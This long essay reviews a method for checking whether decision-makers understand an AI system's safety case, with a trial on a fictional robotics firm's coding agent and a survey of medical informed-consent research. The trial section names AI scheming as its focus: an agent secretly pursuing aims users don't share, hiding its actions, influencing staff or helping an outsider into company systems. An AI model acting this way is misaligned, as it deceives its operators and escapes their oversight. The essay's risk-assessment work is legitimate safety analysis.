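The method requires two documents. An expert on the system writes the Understanding Basis, which sets out what people know about the system and why that is enough for a particular decision. The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement about how much of it she understands.

The Understanding Basis starts from a safety case in the style of Assurance 2.0, a framework that Bloomfield developed with the computer scientist John Rushby. The expert states a main claim, such as "the agent will cause fewer serious delays than the present queue". She breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence, and lists "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. She then examines the whole argument in several ways.

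One test of an assurance argument is internal coherence, meaning whether the conclusion follows, whether it survives the defeaters (reasons to doubt it), and how much doubt remains. Bloomfield and Rushby (2026), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, proposed a way to calculate confidence that uses, among other things, Fréchet bounds, which give the highest and lowest probability that several claims are all true when nobody knows how they are related. Small doubts can add up quickly. If an argument needs ten claims and the expert is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true could be as low as 50 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby still put logic and challenge first, and treat the numbers as an extra check.

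The expert must also show that the argument is tied to evidence. Bloomfield calls this tethering, and calls a coherent account that lacks it "a delusion". The evidence must come from a trustworthy source and be an example of what the argument is about. The hospital would learn little about farmers from a trial on messages from city office workers.

Next, the expert lists the simplifications and says why each is true enough for this decision. She also compares the argument with what people in other fields know, and must explain any surprises. If every other hospital with a similar agent had a nurse check the bottom of the list and this one didn't, the expert would have to justify the difference.

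An argument may also be coherent because its writers left out whatever didn't fit. Barrett and colleagues call this pathological coherence and suggest questions that might expose it, such as whether someone smoothed over an expert's dissent, or whether the argument works only because someone drew the system's boundary too narrowly. Bloomfield added a warning from the philosopher Hannah Arendt that people's first impulse is to force unprecedented events into old categories. A board that thinks of the agent as a faster medical assistant might be doing this.

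### The Personal Understanding Statement

The decision-maker's statement makes one main claim, which is that she understands enough to make this decision. She has to support it for four things:

- the safety justification, meaning the argument that the system is safe and the evidence for it;
- the system in its context, which at the hospital includes the portal, the nurses and the patients as well as the agent;
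- the decision itself, including what it is for and what happens if it is wrong;
- the choice of that decision over the alternatives, which Barrett and colleagues call frame selection.

Without the last of these, the rest are not enough. A board member might know everything about the agent and still not have asked whether the hospital could simply hire three medical assistants instead. Barrett and colleagues would not consider her understanding sufficient, because she would not know whether the hospital needed the agent at all.

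For each of the four, the decision-maker has to show five abilities:

| Ability | What the decision-maker must be able to do | A possible example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Show how a trial on old messages leads to an estimate of two mistakes a week |
| Explain | Put the argument into her own words for someone who may challenge it | Tell a patient, without notes, how her message gets its place in the queue |
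| Predict | Say what would follow if the system, the evidence or the use changed | Say which results would no longer hold if the developer replaced the model |
| Challenge | Find weak points and plausible reasons why the argument might fail | Notice that the trial included no messages in broken English |
| Revise | Say how the argument would have to change to support the decision, and whether that is feasible | Work out whether daily checks by a nurse would rescue the proposal, and who would do them |

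This requires far more than memory and is much harder to fake. Barrett and colleagues suggest making the decision-maker defend the argument without AI, or giving her a plausible AI-written analysis that contains a flaw. Bloomfield calls such obstacles "designed friction" because they stop people from accepting a well-written document without thinking it through.

### Relying on other people's understanding

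No board member could do all this for every part of a frontier model, and Barrett and colleagues don't expect it. For each part, the decision-maker says whether she has direct grasp of it or is relying on warranted deference. She has direct grasp if she can reconstruct, explain and defend the part herself. Otherwise, her deference is warranted if she knows what role the part plays in the argument and can say why she trusts the people who understand it.

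The father who agrees to his son's anaesthetic could meet this standard, because he knows what the anaesthetic is for and can point to the anaesthetist's training and experience. Delaware law similarly protects directors who rely on experts chosen with reasonable care. A director usually has to defend her reliance only if somebody sues, but under this method she would write down her reasons before the decision. If the hospital wrote that it trusted the supplier because he seemed to know what he was talking about, that would be a rather weak reason.

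The decision-maker keeps a register of whatever she doesn't fully understand. For each entry, she records how much of it she understands and whether her decision depends on it. If it doesn't, she may leave the gap alone, which Barrett and colleagues call "felicitous ignorance". If it does, she must close the gap, rely on someone else and state why, or not decide. She also records any unease about the argument, even if she can't yet say what is wrong, so that somebody can look into it.

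Her doubts will sometimes lead the expert to revise the Understanding Basis. When they have finished, the verdict is that her understanding is sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient. An outsider could then read the register and the reasons for deference and judge whether the verdict was fair. This would correct a weakness in NIST's procedure, which doesn't test what the official has understood.

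### A trial on an invented company

Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks. Four team members with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy played the expert and the decision-maker. A research leader and Bloomfield, who had devised the method, supported them.

They invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' software because that would be faster and cheaper. The agent runs on Gemini 2.5, an older Google model that the team picked because Google DeepMind had published a safety case for it. The team concentrated on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its users don't share. Their eventual target was a less than 1 in 10,000 chance that three months of using the agent would lead to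 unacceptable harm at any time in the robots' life. Such harm included a death or a loss of more than $10 million.

The team first considered whether to deploy the agent throughout the company. They hoped to build on Google DeepMind's safety case but found that it depended on Google's own oversight and concerned much larger harms. So they limited the agent to product development. They also widened their definition of the system to include how RobotCorp checks its software and how the robots behave, which let them count safeguards outside the agent. That made the argument look feasible, but nobody had yet built the new safeguards or gathered evidence that they would work.

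The team therefore changed the decision again. The head of product development would decide whether to keep paying for safeguards and evidence, instead of the chief executive deciding whether to deploy the agent. Deployment would be a separate decision later. A mistake at this stage would mostly cost money, and the company could reverse a decision to stop the work.

Barrett and colleagues' main finding was that the method is "generative", meaning that trying to justify their understanding led the team to change the system and the decision. This is plausible, but the trial can't show how much of the change the new method caused. A conventional review of Google DeepMind's safety case had already exposed the problems that made the team narrow the decision, and no second team worked on the same problem in the usual way.

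There is better evidence for two of the added checks. The team examined four simplifications in the argument, including the assumption that an AI system hides its actions much as a person would. None qualified as true enough. Three lacked enough evidence and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth. The team also compared their argument with British government guidance on employees who betray their employers, and realised they hadn't considered whether the agent might influence the people around it or help an outsider get into the company's systems. An ordinary review might have missed these points.

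### What writing the statements exposed

Four team members then each wrote part of a Personal Understanding Statement, covering one of the four things a decision-maker must understand. They had helped to build the argument themselves, yet writing about it forced them to admit that they still didn't understand parts of it. This is one entry from the register, slightly shortened:

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | Resolution |
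|---|---|---|---|
| How the company arrived at the 1 in 10,000 target | Not at all | Yes | Close the gap, defer for stated reasons, or don't decide |

A team member had been working towards a number without knowing where it came from. Another entry, also marked "not at all", was the harm from refusing or delaying deployment. The hospital board could easily have the same gap, because the harm from rejecting the agent is whatever happens to patients in the current queue.

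Other gaps mattered less. One member knew what the Gemini model does in the system but nothing about its internal design, and judged that the decision depended only on the results. The member who wrote about the safety justification was uneasy because the argument seemed so complete, and warned that a good argument can make people feel they understand it before they do.

The trial ended before anyone reached a verdict. Under the method's rules, the head of product development should not have approved even the extra spending until someone had closed the important gaps in understanding or given good reasons for deferring to somebody else. This is mildly encouraging, since a procedure that users always passed would be useless. But a real company might be tempted to change the entry from "not at all" to "partially" and proceed.

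The team also devised tests for the decision-maker. In one, an expert secretly prepares six changes to the situation, such as an unchecked model update or a customer who will accept only a tenth of the loss. For each change, the decision-maker writes how the dangers would shift and which claims would weaken. She passes if at least five of her answers are correct or well reasoned, and any confident mistake goes into the register. Barrett and colleagues don't explain why five is enough, a problem that medical researchers who set pass marks also face.

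In another test, she writes a one-page account of the system and its risks for a production-line operator with no safety training. She passes if a non-specialist who reads it can answer basic questions correctly, and if its simplifications aren't misleading. This test probably helps the people who bear the risk most, since the operator may be standing next to the robot. The hospital could ask each board member to write such a page for the woman with the sore calf, though she would still have no say in the decision.

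### How far down the chain a chief executive may defer

Barrett and colleagues left open how a decision-maker can justify deferring to someone who is also deferring to others. A chief executive may rely on the chief technology officer, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Each may have good reasons to trust the next, but the chief executive can't judge the engineers and may never have met them. If each of the three is right nine times in ten to trust the next person's understanding, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right only about 73 per cent of the time.

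The hospital's chain would be worse because it extends outside the hospital. The board would rely on the IT manager, who relies on the supplier's sales team, who rely on engineers at the developer, and none of those engineers knows the hospital's patients. Sometimes there may be nobody at the end of the chain. One of RobotCorp's proposed safeguards had no precedent, and the team noted that it had no established practice to defer to.

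One of the tests concerns this problem. The decision-maker must say how her decision would change if she learned that the technical team didn't properly understand a risk she had accepted on their word. The question would be useful for any board, but a good answer wouldn't tell her how to discover the team's misunderstanding in time. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people who build the argument together will learn what the others do and don't understand. That might work for six people over 12 weeks, but it is harder to imagine it working for a hospital and a developer whose staff never meet.

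### Understanding the wrong argument

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats the suitability of safety cases for frontier AI as an open question. Engineers designed them for mature technologies with well-known dangers. A safety case can't rule out risks that nobody has thought of, so it may create a false sense of safety. The Understanding Basis has the same weakness, because a decision-maker could understand an argument very well even if it leaves out the most important danger. The search for defeaters and awkward facts should help, but the people searching may have the same blind spots as the people who wrote the argument.

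The company's choice of main claim causes a similar problem. RobotCorp decided what counted as unacceptable harm, and the team built the argument around that. If the hospital's claim covered only deaths and lawsuits, a board member might pass nearly every test without learning that hundreds of patients a year would wait longer in pain. One of the sample questions could expose this, because to answer it she must describe an outcome in which the decision was right according to the safety case but would have been wrong if the case had covered more. The woman who waits three days with a bladder infection would be an excellent answer, but the method doesn't require the board to do anything for her.

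Barrett and colleagues also sketched how the method might apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international treaty against building superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues didn't have time to write a Personal Understanding Statement for a head of government. They thought most of the Understanding Basis would still work, but nobody can test a system that doesn't exist and has no predecessors. Most of the evidence would have to support theories and analogies, and reviewers could judge only the quality of the reasoning. Deference would be weaker too, because nobody has experience of such a system. They suggested that understanding our inability to understand it might be useful. In the register, this inability would be a gap that the decision depends on, and so a reason not to go ahead. The hospital's agent is an easier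 case because the hospital can test it, though not on every message it will receive.

### Tests that nobody has taken

Barrett and colleagues devised their tests but never gave them to a decision-maker, or even to one another. Nobody knows whether the tests would distinguish people who understand a system from people who talk well, or whether those who pass make better decisions. The marking is also a problem, because either the project group or the decision-maker herself would mark most of the answers about the decision and why it was chosen over others. People who mark themselves may overrate their own understanding, as Trans Union's directors probably would have when they agreed to sell the company.

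The trial is weak evidence in other ways. Every participant was an author of the paper, the company was imaginary, and much of the evidence for its safeguards was still "to be gathered". The trial shows that a small team can write these documents and learn something from writing them.

The amount of work could put off a real deployer. Six people worked on RobotCorp for 12 weeks without finishing, and a hospital that can't fill three vacancies won't have such a team to spare. Barrett and colleagues recommend doing only as much as the decision needs, and abandoning a line of argument as soon as a serious defeater appears. A board could start much smaller. It could ask two members to explain the agent to a nurse without notes, write down what they couldn't answer, and postpone the vote if any of it mattered. Nobody has tested this on boards, but medical researchers have often asked patients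 and research volunteers to show what they understood after hearing the risks explained.

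## Whether telling people about risks makes them understand

Medical researchers have tested what people take in from consent forms and conversations since at least 1969. Most of these studies concern clinical trials, where ethics committees require a careful explanation, so they show what disclosure can achieve under fairly good conditions.

### What people in clinical trials understand

Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants. Most were adult patients, but 34 of the groups were parents or guardians who had decided for someone else. These are the average shares who understood each point:

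| What participants had to know | Share who knew it |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| How the researchers would keep their data confidential | 66.2% |
| They could get other treatment if they withdrew | 64.1% |
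| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| The treatment might not help them | 62.4% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% |
| Chance would decide which treatment they got | 52.1% |

A quarter of participants did not know they could leave the trial, and nearly half did not know that chance would decide their treatment. If randomisation counts as important, the standard view would make about half of all consents to randomised trials invalid, even without considering the other twelve points. These averages are rough because the studies differed greatly. The share who understood randomisation could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 63 per cent.

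Two-thirds of participants understood the risks, but only 55 per cent could name one. The two figures come from different studies, but the gap fits what Tam and colleagues also found, that people did worse on several points when they had to answer in their own words. People can guess when they pick from a list. Similarly, a board member might tick a box to confirm that the agent sometimes misranks messages but be unable to say which ones.

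Understanding did not improve over thirty years, despite many attempts to make consent better. Tam and colleagues suggested that people may already understand as much as they ever will, that trials have become more complicated, that researchers haven't tried hard enough, or that there were too few data to detect an improvement. A 2024 update by Wu, Wang and colleagues, *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, is no more encouraging, putting understanding of randomisation at 39.4 per cent and of placebos at 4.8 per cent. The placebo figure is so far below the earlier 53.3 per cent that the difference is probably due more to which studies were averaged than to any change in what patients understood.

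Results also depend heavily on how researchers test understanding. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies that used questionnaires to test knowledge. Only 7 per cent of participants in a malaria vaccine study in Mali knew the side effects. Everyone in one group of Italian patients knew the risks, but they could look up the answers in the consent form. A board can look things up too, so a memory test would underestimate its understanding.

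People are poor judges of their own understanding. In an Argentine study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, 51.4 per cent of patients rated their knowledge of their trial as high, but only 14.3 per cent scored high when tested.

A low score may mean that nobody explained the risks, rather than that the explanation failed. Tiruneh, Yilma and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas*, questioned 338 Ethiopian parents who had taken part in surveys of child malnutrition. Sixty-nine per cent said that nobody had told them about the risks. Some may have forgotten, but 65 per cent remembered hearing the purpose of the research. Only 26 per cent knew that it was research, and more than half thought it was part of their health care.

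### The therapeutic misconception

Many patients in trials confuse research with ordinary care, a mistake like the Ethiopian parents'. This is called the therapeutic misconception, and it is what Sreenivasan and Bromwich disagreed about. In ordinary care, a doctor changes a treatment that isn't working, but in a trial a computer may pick the treatment at random and the rules may forbid changing the dose.

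People can hold the misconception even when they know the facts. A patient may remember that a computer assigns the treatments and still feel sure that her doctor would never let her get the worse one. Giving her more facts may not help, because she misinterprets what is going on.

In 1999, researchers in Boston began sending a questionnaire to cancer patients who had just joined a trial, and 207 of 287 replied. Ninety per cent were satisfied with the consent process, and 84 per cent said they had read the form carefully. Yet 70 per cent did not recognise that the treatment was unproven, and 63 per cent did not recognise that the trial might carry more risk than standard treatment. Asked about that added risk, 26 per cent were unsure and 38 per cent believed there was none. Those who believed there was none were probably worse off, since a patient who is unsure may at least ask. Some patients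 assigned to standard treatment seem to have answered about their own treatment rather than the whole trial, but this can't explain most of the errors, because only about a quarter of the patients were in trials that assigned some patients to standard treatment.

The researchers then gave the same questions to the staff who had obtained the consents, and the 61 who replied averaged about 92 out of 100. But fewer than half agreed that the main reason for cancer trials is to improve treatment for future patients. Some may have understood the official answer and disagreed with it, since doctors often recommend a trial because they think it is the patient's best option. Still, the result suggests that expertise protects people better against not knowing the facts of a trial than against misunderstanding its purpose.

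A hospital board could easily make a similar mistake about a system card by assuming that the developer ran its tests to find out whether the model was safe for organisations like the hospital. More likely, the developer was deciding whether to release a general-purpose model, and tested whether it would help someone make a weapon, not whether it would notice a blood clot. A board member could remember every result correctly and still misunderstand what the results meant for patients.

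### What helps people understand

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent, all tested in randomised trials. The average effects below are in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 would lift a typical participant above about 84 per cent of the people who got the ordinary explanation.

| What researchers tried | Number of attempts | Number with a statistically significant improvement | Average effect, where calculated |
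|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten forms | 22 | 9 | 1.73 |
| Video, audio or computer presentations | 16 | 5 | 0.30, which could be chance |
| Longer discussion | 6 | 3 | 0.53 or 1.03 |
| Quizzes with feedback | 3 | 1 | – |
| Other methods | 7 | 2 | – |

Nishimura and colleagues report two figures for longer discussion, one in their summary and another in their results. Either would be a worthwhile improvement, but each is an average of only four studies.

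Rewritten forms look best in the table, but much of their advantage comes from experiments in which people only imagined joining a trial. The average effect was 2.23 in those experiments and 0.57 in real trials, and the effect in real trials could be due to chance. The forms also helped less when a staff member was present, perhaps because people could get much of the same help by asking questions.

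The best recent trial of consent forms has the same weakness. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) started with a 21-page form that a drug company had used in a stroke study in 30 countries. They rewrote it as 14 pages of plain language, with tables of risks and a timeline of visits. They also made a three-page version from a US Food and Drug Administration template. Each of 334 American adults was given one of the three forms, imagined being a patient, and answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

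Readers of the 14-page form got 79.3 per cent of the answers right, compared with 65.7 per cent for the original and 69.3 per cent for the three-page version. The difference was larger for the drug's most common risk. Only 31 per cent of people who read the original could name it, compared with 68 per cent of those who read the 14-page form. Cutting the original to three pages produced no clear gain in the overall score, so a developer can't assume that a one-page summary of its system card will be enough. More than 93 per cent of the readers of each form felt well informed, even though most readers of the original couldn't name the drug's most common risk.

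Plain language helped in other experiments too. In *Simplifying informed consent as a universal precaution*, Feinberg, Gajra and colleagues (2024) found that 192 adults in Georgia did significantly better on a simplified form. Having a form in their own language matters even more for people who speak little English. In *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, 91 people with limited English went through a simulated consent for cancer treatment. Of those with a bilingual form, 60 per cent understood that the treatment would not cure the disease, compared with 35 per cent of those with an English form. The other 40 per cent of those with the bilingual form still missed perhaps the most important fact about the treatment.

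The evidence on video is mixed. *Improving patient understanding of intravenous zoledronic acid treatment using an audiovisual resource* cites an analysis of 29 randomised trials, which found that audiovisual aids helped patients remember more straight afterwards. But Gouda, Glover and colleagues (2026), in *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension*, found no benefit in a real study of heart disease and obesity. They randomly assigned 1,535 people to receive an 11-page text, either alone or with a video of about 13 minutes featuring a doctor, a patient or an animation. Among those who agreed to join, 87 per cent of the text-only group got at least five of seven questions right, and none of the video groups did better. The questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference, and nobody tested the people who declined.

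Talking with people can greatly improve their understanding, depending on the kind of conversation. In one trial that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, a telephone call from a cancer nurse raised patients' understanding scores from 66 to 83 per cent. In another, an extra talk with the doctor who was enrolling HIV patients raised scores only from 60 to 63 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Group discussions for parents in India made no difference.

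In Haiti, volunteers for an HIV study had to pass an oral test before joining. When a doctor explained the study in a single meeting, three of 15 volunteers passed. The researchers then had a counsellor explain it over three meetings, and 24 of the next 30 passed. According to Mantell (2002), the counsellor was a Haitian social worker who used visual props. The study was small, changed several things at once and didn't assign volunteers at random, so it can't show whether the counsellor, the props or the extra time made the difference. But it is good evidence that people who fail after one explanation may be capable of understanding a better one. This matters for the hospital board, which will probably get only one presentation from a salesman.

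### Explanations by AI

An AI model can rewrite a form in seconds and answer as many questions as a patient has, so it might provide the long conversation that busy doctors can't. So far, researchers have mostly tested whether its text is accurate and easy to read. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, 28 of which examined AI answers to patients' questions or AI-written documents. One study, *Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* (Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues, 2025), judged AI-written consent forms on how readable, understandable and actionable they were. A readable form is useful, but its readability doesn't show that anyone who read it understood the risks.

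Only five studies in the review used AI in the consent process itself. In a randomised trial in Turkey, patients who could ask GPT-3 questions before a heart examination understood its risks significantly better than patients who had only the usual talk with a doctor. In a Canadian trial, men who used GPT-4 before an appointment about a vasectomy needed about three minutes less with the doctor. The doctor also thought they understood more, but this was an impression rather than a test result, and the doctor may have known who had used the chatbot. A Chinese trial with knee patients found less anxiety and more satisfaction, but neither shows that patients understood more, since they can be calm because they have missed something.

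These models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably explain an operation better. But some of the problems have less to do with ability. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* reports that, with one exception, the chatbots' answers were like a form in that they didn't check whether the reader had understood or invite questions. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which more than 80 per cent of participants said that GPT-4's summaries of cancer trial forms had improved their understanding, but the model made mistakes when it went beyond the form.

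A board member who doesn't understand the system card might learn more by explaining it to a chatbot and letting it question her than by asking the chatbot to explain it, since having to explain AI-written code seems to have helped novice programmers who later had to repair it. But neither she nor the chatbot could learn from the card how the agent handles an old farmer's "indigestion" if the developer never tested that.

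### The case against mandated disclosure

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think that consent forms are one case of a much wider failure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they considered laws that make one party inform another before a decision, including the laws behind mortgage papers and website terms of use. Such a law works only if lawmakers identify the right information, companies present it well, and readers notice, read, understand and use it, which they argued rarely happens.

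Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame much of disclosure's failure on quantity. One document may contain more than anyone can absorb, and even short documents add up because people have so many to read. Many people also don't want to study every decision they face. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think simpler forms won't solve this, because a mortgage or a cancer treatment is still complicated when the form is short. They also think disclosure could do harm, since lawmakers may require it instead of something more effective. They would rather people got good advice than more data.

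Emanuel and colleagues' trial is a partial reply. Better writing more than doubled the share of readers who could name the drug's most common risk, so bad forms cause some of the failure. Ben-Shahar and Schneider could answer that nearly a third of readers still couldn't name it, even though they knew they would be tested and had only one form to read. A hospital that buys forty software products a year has far more to read, with a set of documents for each product.

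Disclosure can also work when hardly anyone reads it. George Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman argued in *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* (2014) that having to publish something can change what a company does. When American food labels had to list trans fats, many manufacturers removed them from their products. A developer that had to publish how often its model misjudges messages in broken English would have a reason to improve it. A few expert readers, such as regulators, journalists or a consultant who works for many hospitals, could also protect everyone else.

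These are good reasons to keep disclosure rules, but they are about improving products and informing experts. The hospital board could benefit from both and still not understand what it was approving.

### What carries over to a hospital board

A board has several advantages over a patient. Its members aren't ill, and Tam and colleagues found that critically ill patients were less likely to be able to name a risk. Board members can take the system card home, postpone the vote, send the developer questions and pay someone to check the answers. They are probably also better educated than most patients, which helps, though perhaps less than one would expect. In the Boston survey, people with a college education scored about five points higher out of 100, after adjustment for other differences.

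The patients had an advantage over the board because they were reading about their own bodies. If most of them missed the added risk after saying they had read the form carefully, a board member with nineteen other items on the agenda may not do better. It is unclear whether deciding for someone else makes people more attentive. Tam and colleagues included many parents and guardians but did not analyse the effect of deciding for another person. A board also decides as a group, which could help if one member understands the agent and explains it to the rest, or hurt if each assumes that another has read the card.

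Commercial pressure makes matters worse. The supplier wants a sale and the hospital wants to fill a gap left by three assistants, so nobody at the meeting gains much by discussing what could go wrong. Medical researchers have a similar incentive because they want volunteers, but an ethics committee has at least read their consent form first, whereas no such committee has to approve the supplier's slides.

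The biggest difference is that nobody has established the agent's risks at this hospital. Emanuel and colleagues could mark an answer about the most common risk as right or wrong because earlier research had established what the drug did. A board member who said the agent misses one urgent message in twenty might be repeating the developer's figure correctly and still be badly wrong about her own patients.

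Phase I trials, the first tests of a drug in people, are probably the closest medical comparison, because the researchers don't yet know all the risks. Tam and colleagues found that participants in these trials were more likely than others to know about the risks and their right to withdraw, but less likely to know what the trial was for and more likely to have the therapeutic misconception. A board could likewise learn every known weakness of a new AI agent without realising that its own patients would be the first real test.

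## Where to set the pass mark, and what to do with those who fail

Suppose the hospital board agreed to take a test on its AI agent before voting. Somebody would have to decide how many questions the members must get right and what happens if they don't. Researchers have studied both problems closely for biobanks, which store people's blood and health records for future research.

### A panel that backed down

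For *Informed consent for biobanking* (2015), Beskow, Dombeck and colleagues recruited 51 experts, including geneticists, biobank managers, ethicists and people who spoke for research participants. Over three rounds of online surveys, the experts read a model consent form with 16 sections. For each section, they stated the least a volunteer must be able to say in his own words for his consent to be valid. The researchers told them that if a volunteer couldn't give that answer, a coordinator would go over the section with him again, and if he still couldn't, he would not be allowed to take part.

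The experts named 238 facts in the first round, but by the third at least 70 per cent of the experts agreed on 15 of the 16 topics. The exception was an American law against genetic discrimination. Volunteers had to know only basic facts, such as that they shouldn't expect to benefit and that they could leave the project.

The 70 per cent rule was partly a matter of choice, since researchers who use this method have suggested anything from 51 to 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the panel would have agreed on only 11 topics. Agreement was weakest on the risks, where the proposed answer was just that someone might get access to information about the volunteer. Most of the experts who objected thought this was too little.

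Beskow, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Improving biobank consent comprehension*, turned the agreed answers into a true-or-false quiz and gave it to a national sample of American adults who had read either a traditional or a simplified consent form. Anyone who got a question wrong reread that part of the form and then answered a second question on the same point. This raised scores at every level of education, whereas the simplified form made no significant difference to the least educated group. After the retest, about a third of people still didn't have a perfect score, so a biobank following the panel's rule would have to turn them away.

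Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) took these results back to the panel in *Exploring understanding of “understanding”*. For each question, they showed the experts how many people had got it wrong twice and asked what should happen to those people. On several points that the panel had called essential, more than 30 per cent of the experts now said these people should be allowed to enrol anyway, so the panel no longer had a consensus. Many others chose further review, which postpones the decision. The experts had known since the first round that people who failed would be excluded, but they hadn't known how many there would be.

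Patients in a real clinic did worse still. Kasperbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Biobank Consent into a Healthcare Setting*, put 11 of the questions to 258 people who had joined a biobank while waiting for a doctor or a blood test. They chose questions that the panel still considered important after seeing the survey. The average score was 53 per cent, and nobody got everything right. Halfway through the study, the researchers added a short list of key points to the end of the form, but the average stayed at 53 per cent. Most people answered several days after joining, so they had probably forgotten some of what they once knew.

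### What the experts said afterwards

Beskow and Weinfurt then interviewed about half the panel. "We all kinda backed down," one member said. Several had assumed that nearly everyone would find these points easy. Others reasoned that if so many people missed a fact, it might not be important enough to exclude anyone for. A few said that the failure rate has nothing to do with what people must understand. Those few were mostly right, because a fact necessary for valid consent is still necessary when many people miss it. But a high failure rate can show that a question is badly written, and it can make experts ask whether they ever thought the fact was necessary.

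More than three-quarters of the interviewees wanted a minimum level of understanding. Yet about half would have enrolled people who didn't reach it, including roughly a third of those who wanted the minimum. Some said adults may decide for themselves how much they need to know. Others pointed to the low risks of biobanks, the committees that oversee them, the value of the research, or the cost of teaching everyone. Some saw no dilemma, because they believed a patient explainer could make any competent adult understand. The survey can't show whether they were right, because its participants only reread a form.

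The interviewers also asked about a late-stage trial of a cancer drug that can make people very ill. Everyone thought understanding mattered more there, but nearly everyone kept the same view on whether people who fail should be excluded. If the low risk of biobanks had been their main reason for leniency, more of them would probably have changed their minds.

Beskow and Weinfurt suggested that understanding might be better seen as an ethical aspiration than a requirement, much as Sreenivasan had argued. Beskow added, in an announcement by Vanderbilt University Medical Center, that researchers still have an obligation to promote it. The panel's change of mind is good evidence that experts find it hard to enforce a pass mark. It's weaker evidence that they shouldn't enforce one, because most people find it unpleasant to turn away someone who wants to help.

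### Four ways to test understanding

A pass mark is only as good as the test it belongs to, and each common method misses something.

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Whether a person recognises correct statements | Guessing, and people who understand but are bad at tests |
| Restating in one's own words | Whether she can recall and explain the facts | People who understand but explain badly; results also depend on who marks |
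| Structured interview | Whether she can understand, reason about the facts and apply them to herself | Detailed knowledge, if the questions are general |
| Self-rating | Whether she feels she has understood | Misunderstandings she isn't aware of |

Quizzes are cheap, but people can pass them without knowing much. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *True/False Comprehension Assessment for Biobanking*, for example, each of the 21 questions has a second version for the retest, with the opposite correct answer. Someone who ticked "true" every time without reading the questions would get 12 right at first and the other nine right on the retest, for a perfect score.

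Quizzes can also fail people who do understand. Lindegger, Quayle and colleagues (2012), in *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials*, noted that true-or-false and multiple-choice questions can be difficult for volunteers with little schooling or no experience of tests.

Several of Beskow and Weinfurt's interviewees preferred to have people restate the information in their own words, which doctors call teach-back. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study of patients in Romania, found that what patients understood differed from what they thought they understood, and it also recommends teach-back. The method requires a listener who has time and knows the right answers. The IT manager who gave the presentation at the hospital might not know those answers.

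Structured interviews come mostly from research on dementia and mental illness, where researchers need to know whether someone is able to decide at all. The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR) takes about 20 minutes and covers four abilities: understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, reasoning about them, and expressing a choice. It has no pass mark, so the interviewer has to judge. The University of California, San Diego Brief Assessment of Capacity to Consent (UBACC) takes about five minutes. According to *Patient reported measures of informed consent for clinical trials*, it has ten questions worth up to two points each, including one on whether the study is mainly research or treatment.

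The UBACC's usual pass mark is 14.5 out of 20 and, unlike most pass marks, is backed by some evidence. *Promoting successful participation of people living with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias* reports that scores above it were 89 per cent sensitive and 100 per cent specific for capacity to consent, meaning that about one in nine people who were able to decide fell short, but nobody who was unable to decide passed. However, *SUCCEED Africa*, a study of people with psychosis in four African countries, uses an adapted version with a pass mark of 12, and a guardian can consent for anyone who falls short.

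Board members would presumably pass a capacity test easily. But the idea of appreciation would still be useful to them, because a member may know that the agent misses one urgent message in twenty and still assume that it won't happen at their own hospital.

Self-rating is the weakest test of the four, but it can help improve a document because readers can say which passages they found hard, as Bossert and Strech pointed out.

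Researchers have paid little attention to whether their tests work. *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies and found only three instruments with good evidence that they measure understanding reliably. The most popular one, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, did relatively poorly. None of the three was designed for a hospital board, which would have to write its own test and could not be sure at first that it worked.

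### Ten questions and a retry

Researchers who set pass marks choose quite different ones. An HIV study in Kenya (*Reported willingness to participate in a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial*) required eight right answers out of ten and allowed two attempts. In Nairobi, researchers who were about to infect healthy volunteers with malaria required a perfect score within three attempts. *Lessons learnt from the first controlled human malaria infection study* (Hodgson, Juma and colleagues, 2015) reports that all 146 people who came for screening failed at first and 55 per cent needed all three attempts, although volunteers had to have finished secondary school. An investigator answered their questions between attempts. Apparently they all eventually passed, which suggests that a strict pass mark need not exclude many people if someone explains what they got wrong, though some may only have learned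 which answers to give.

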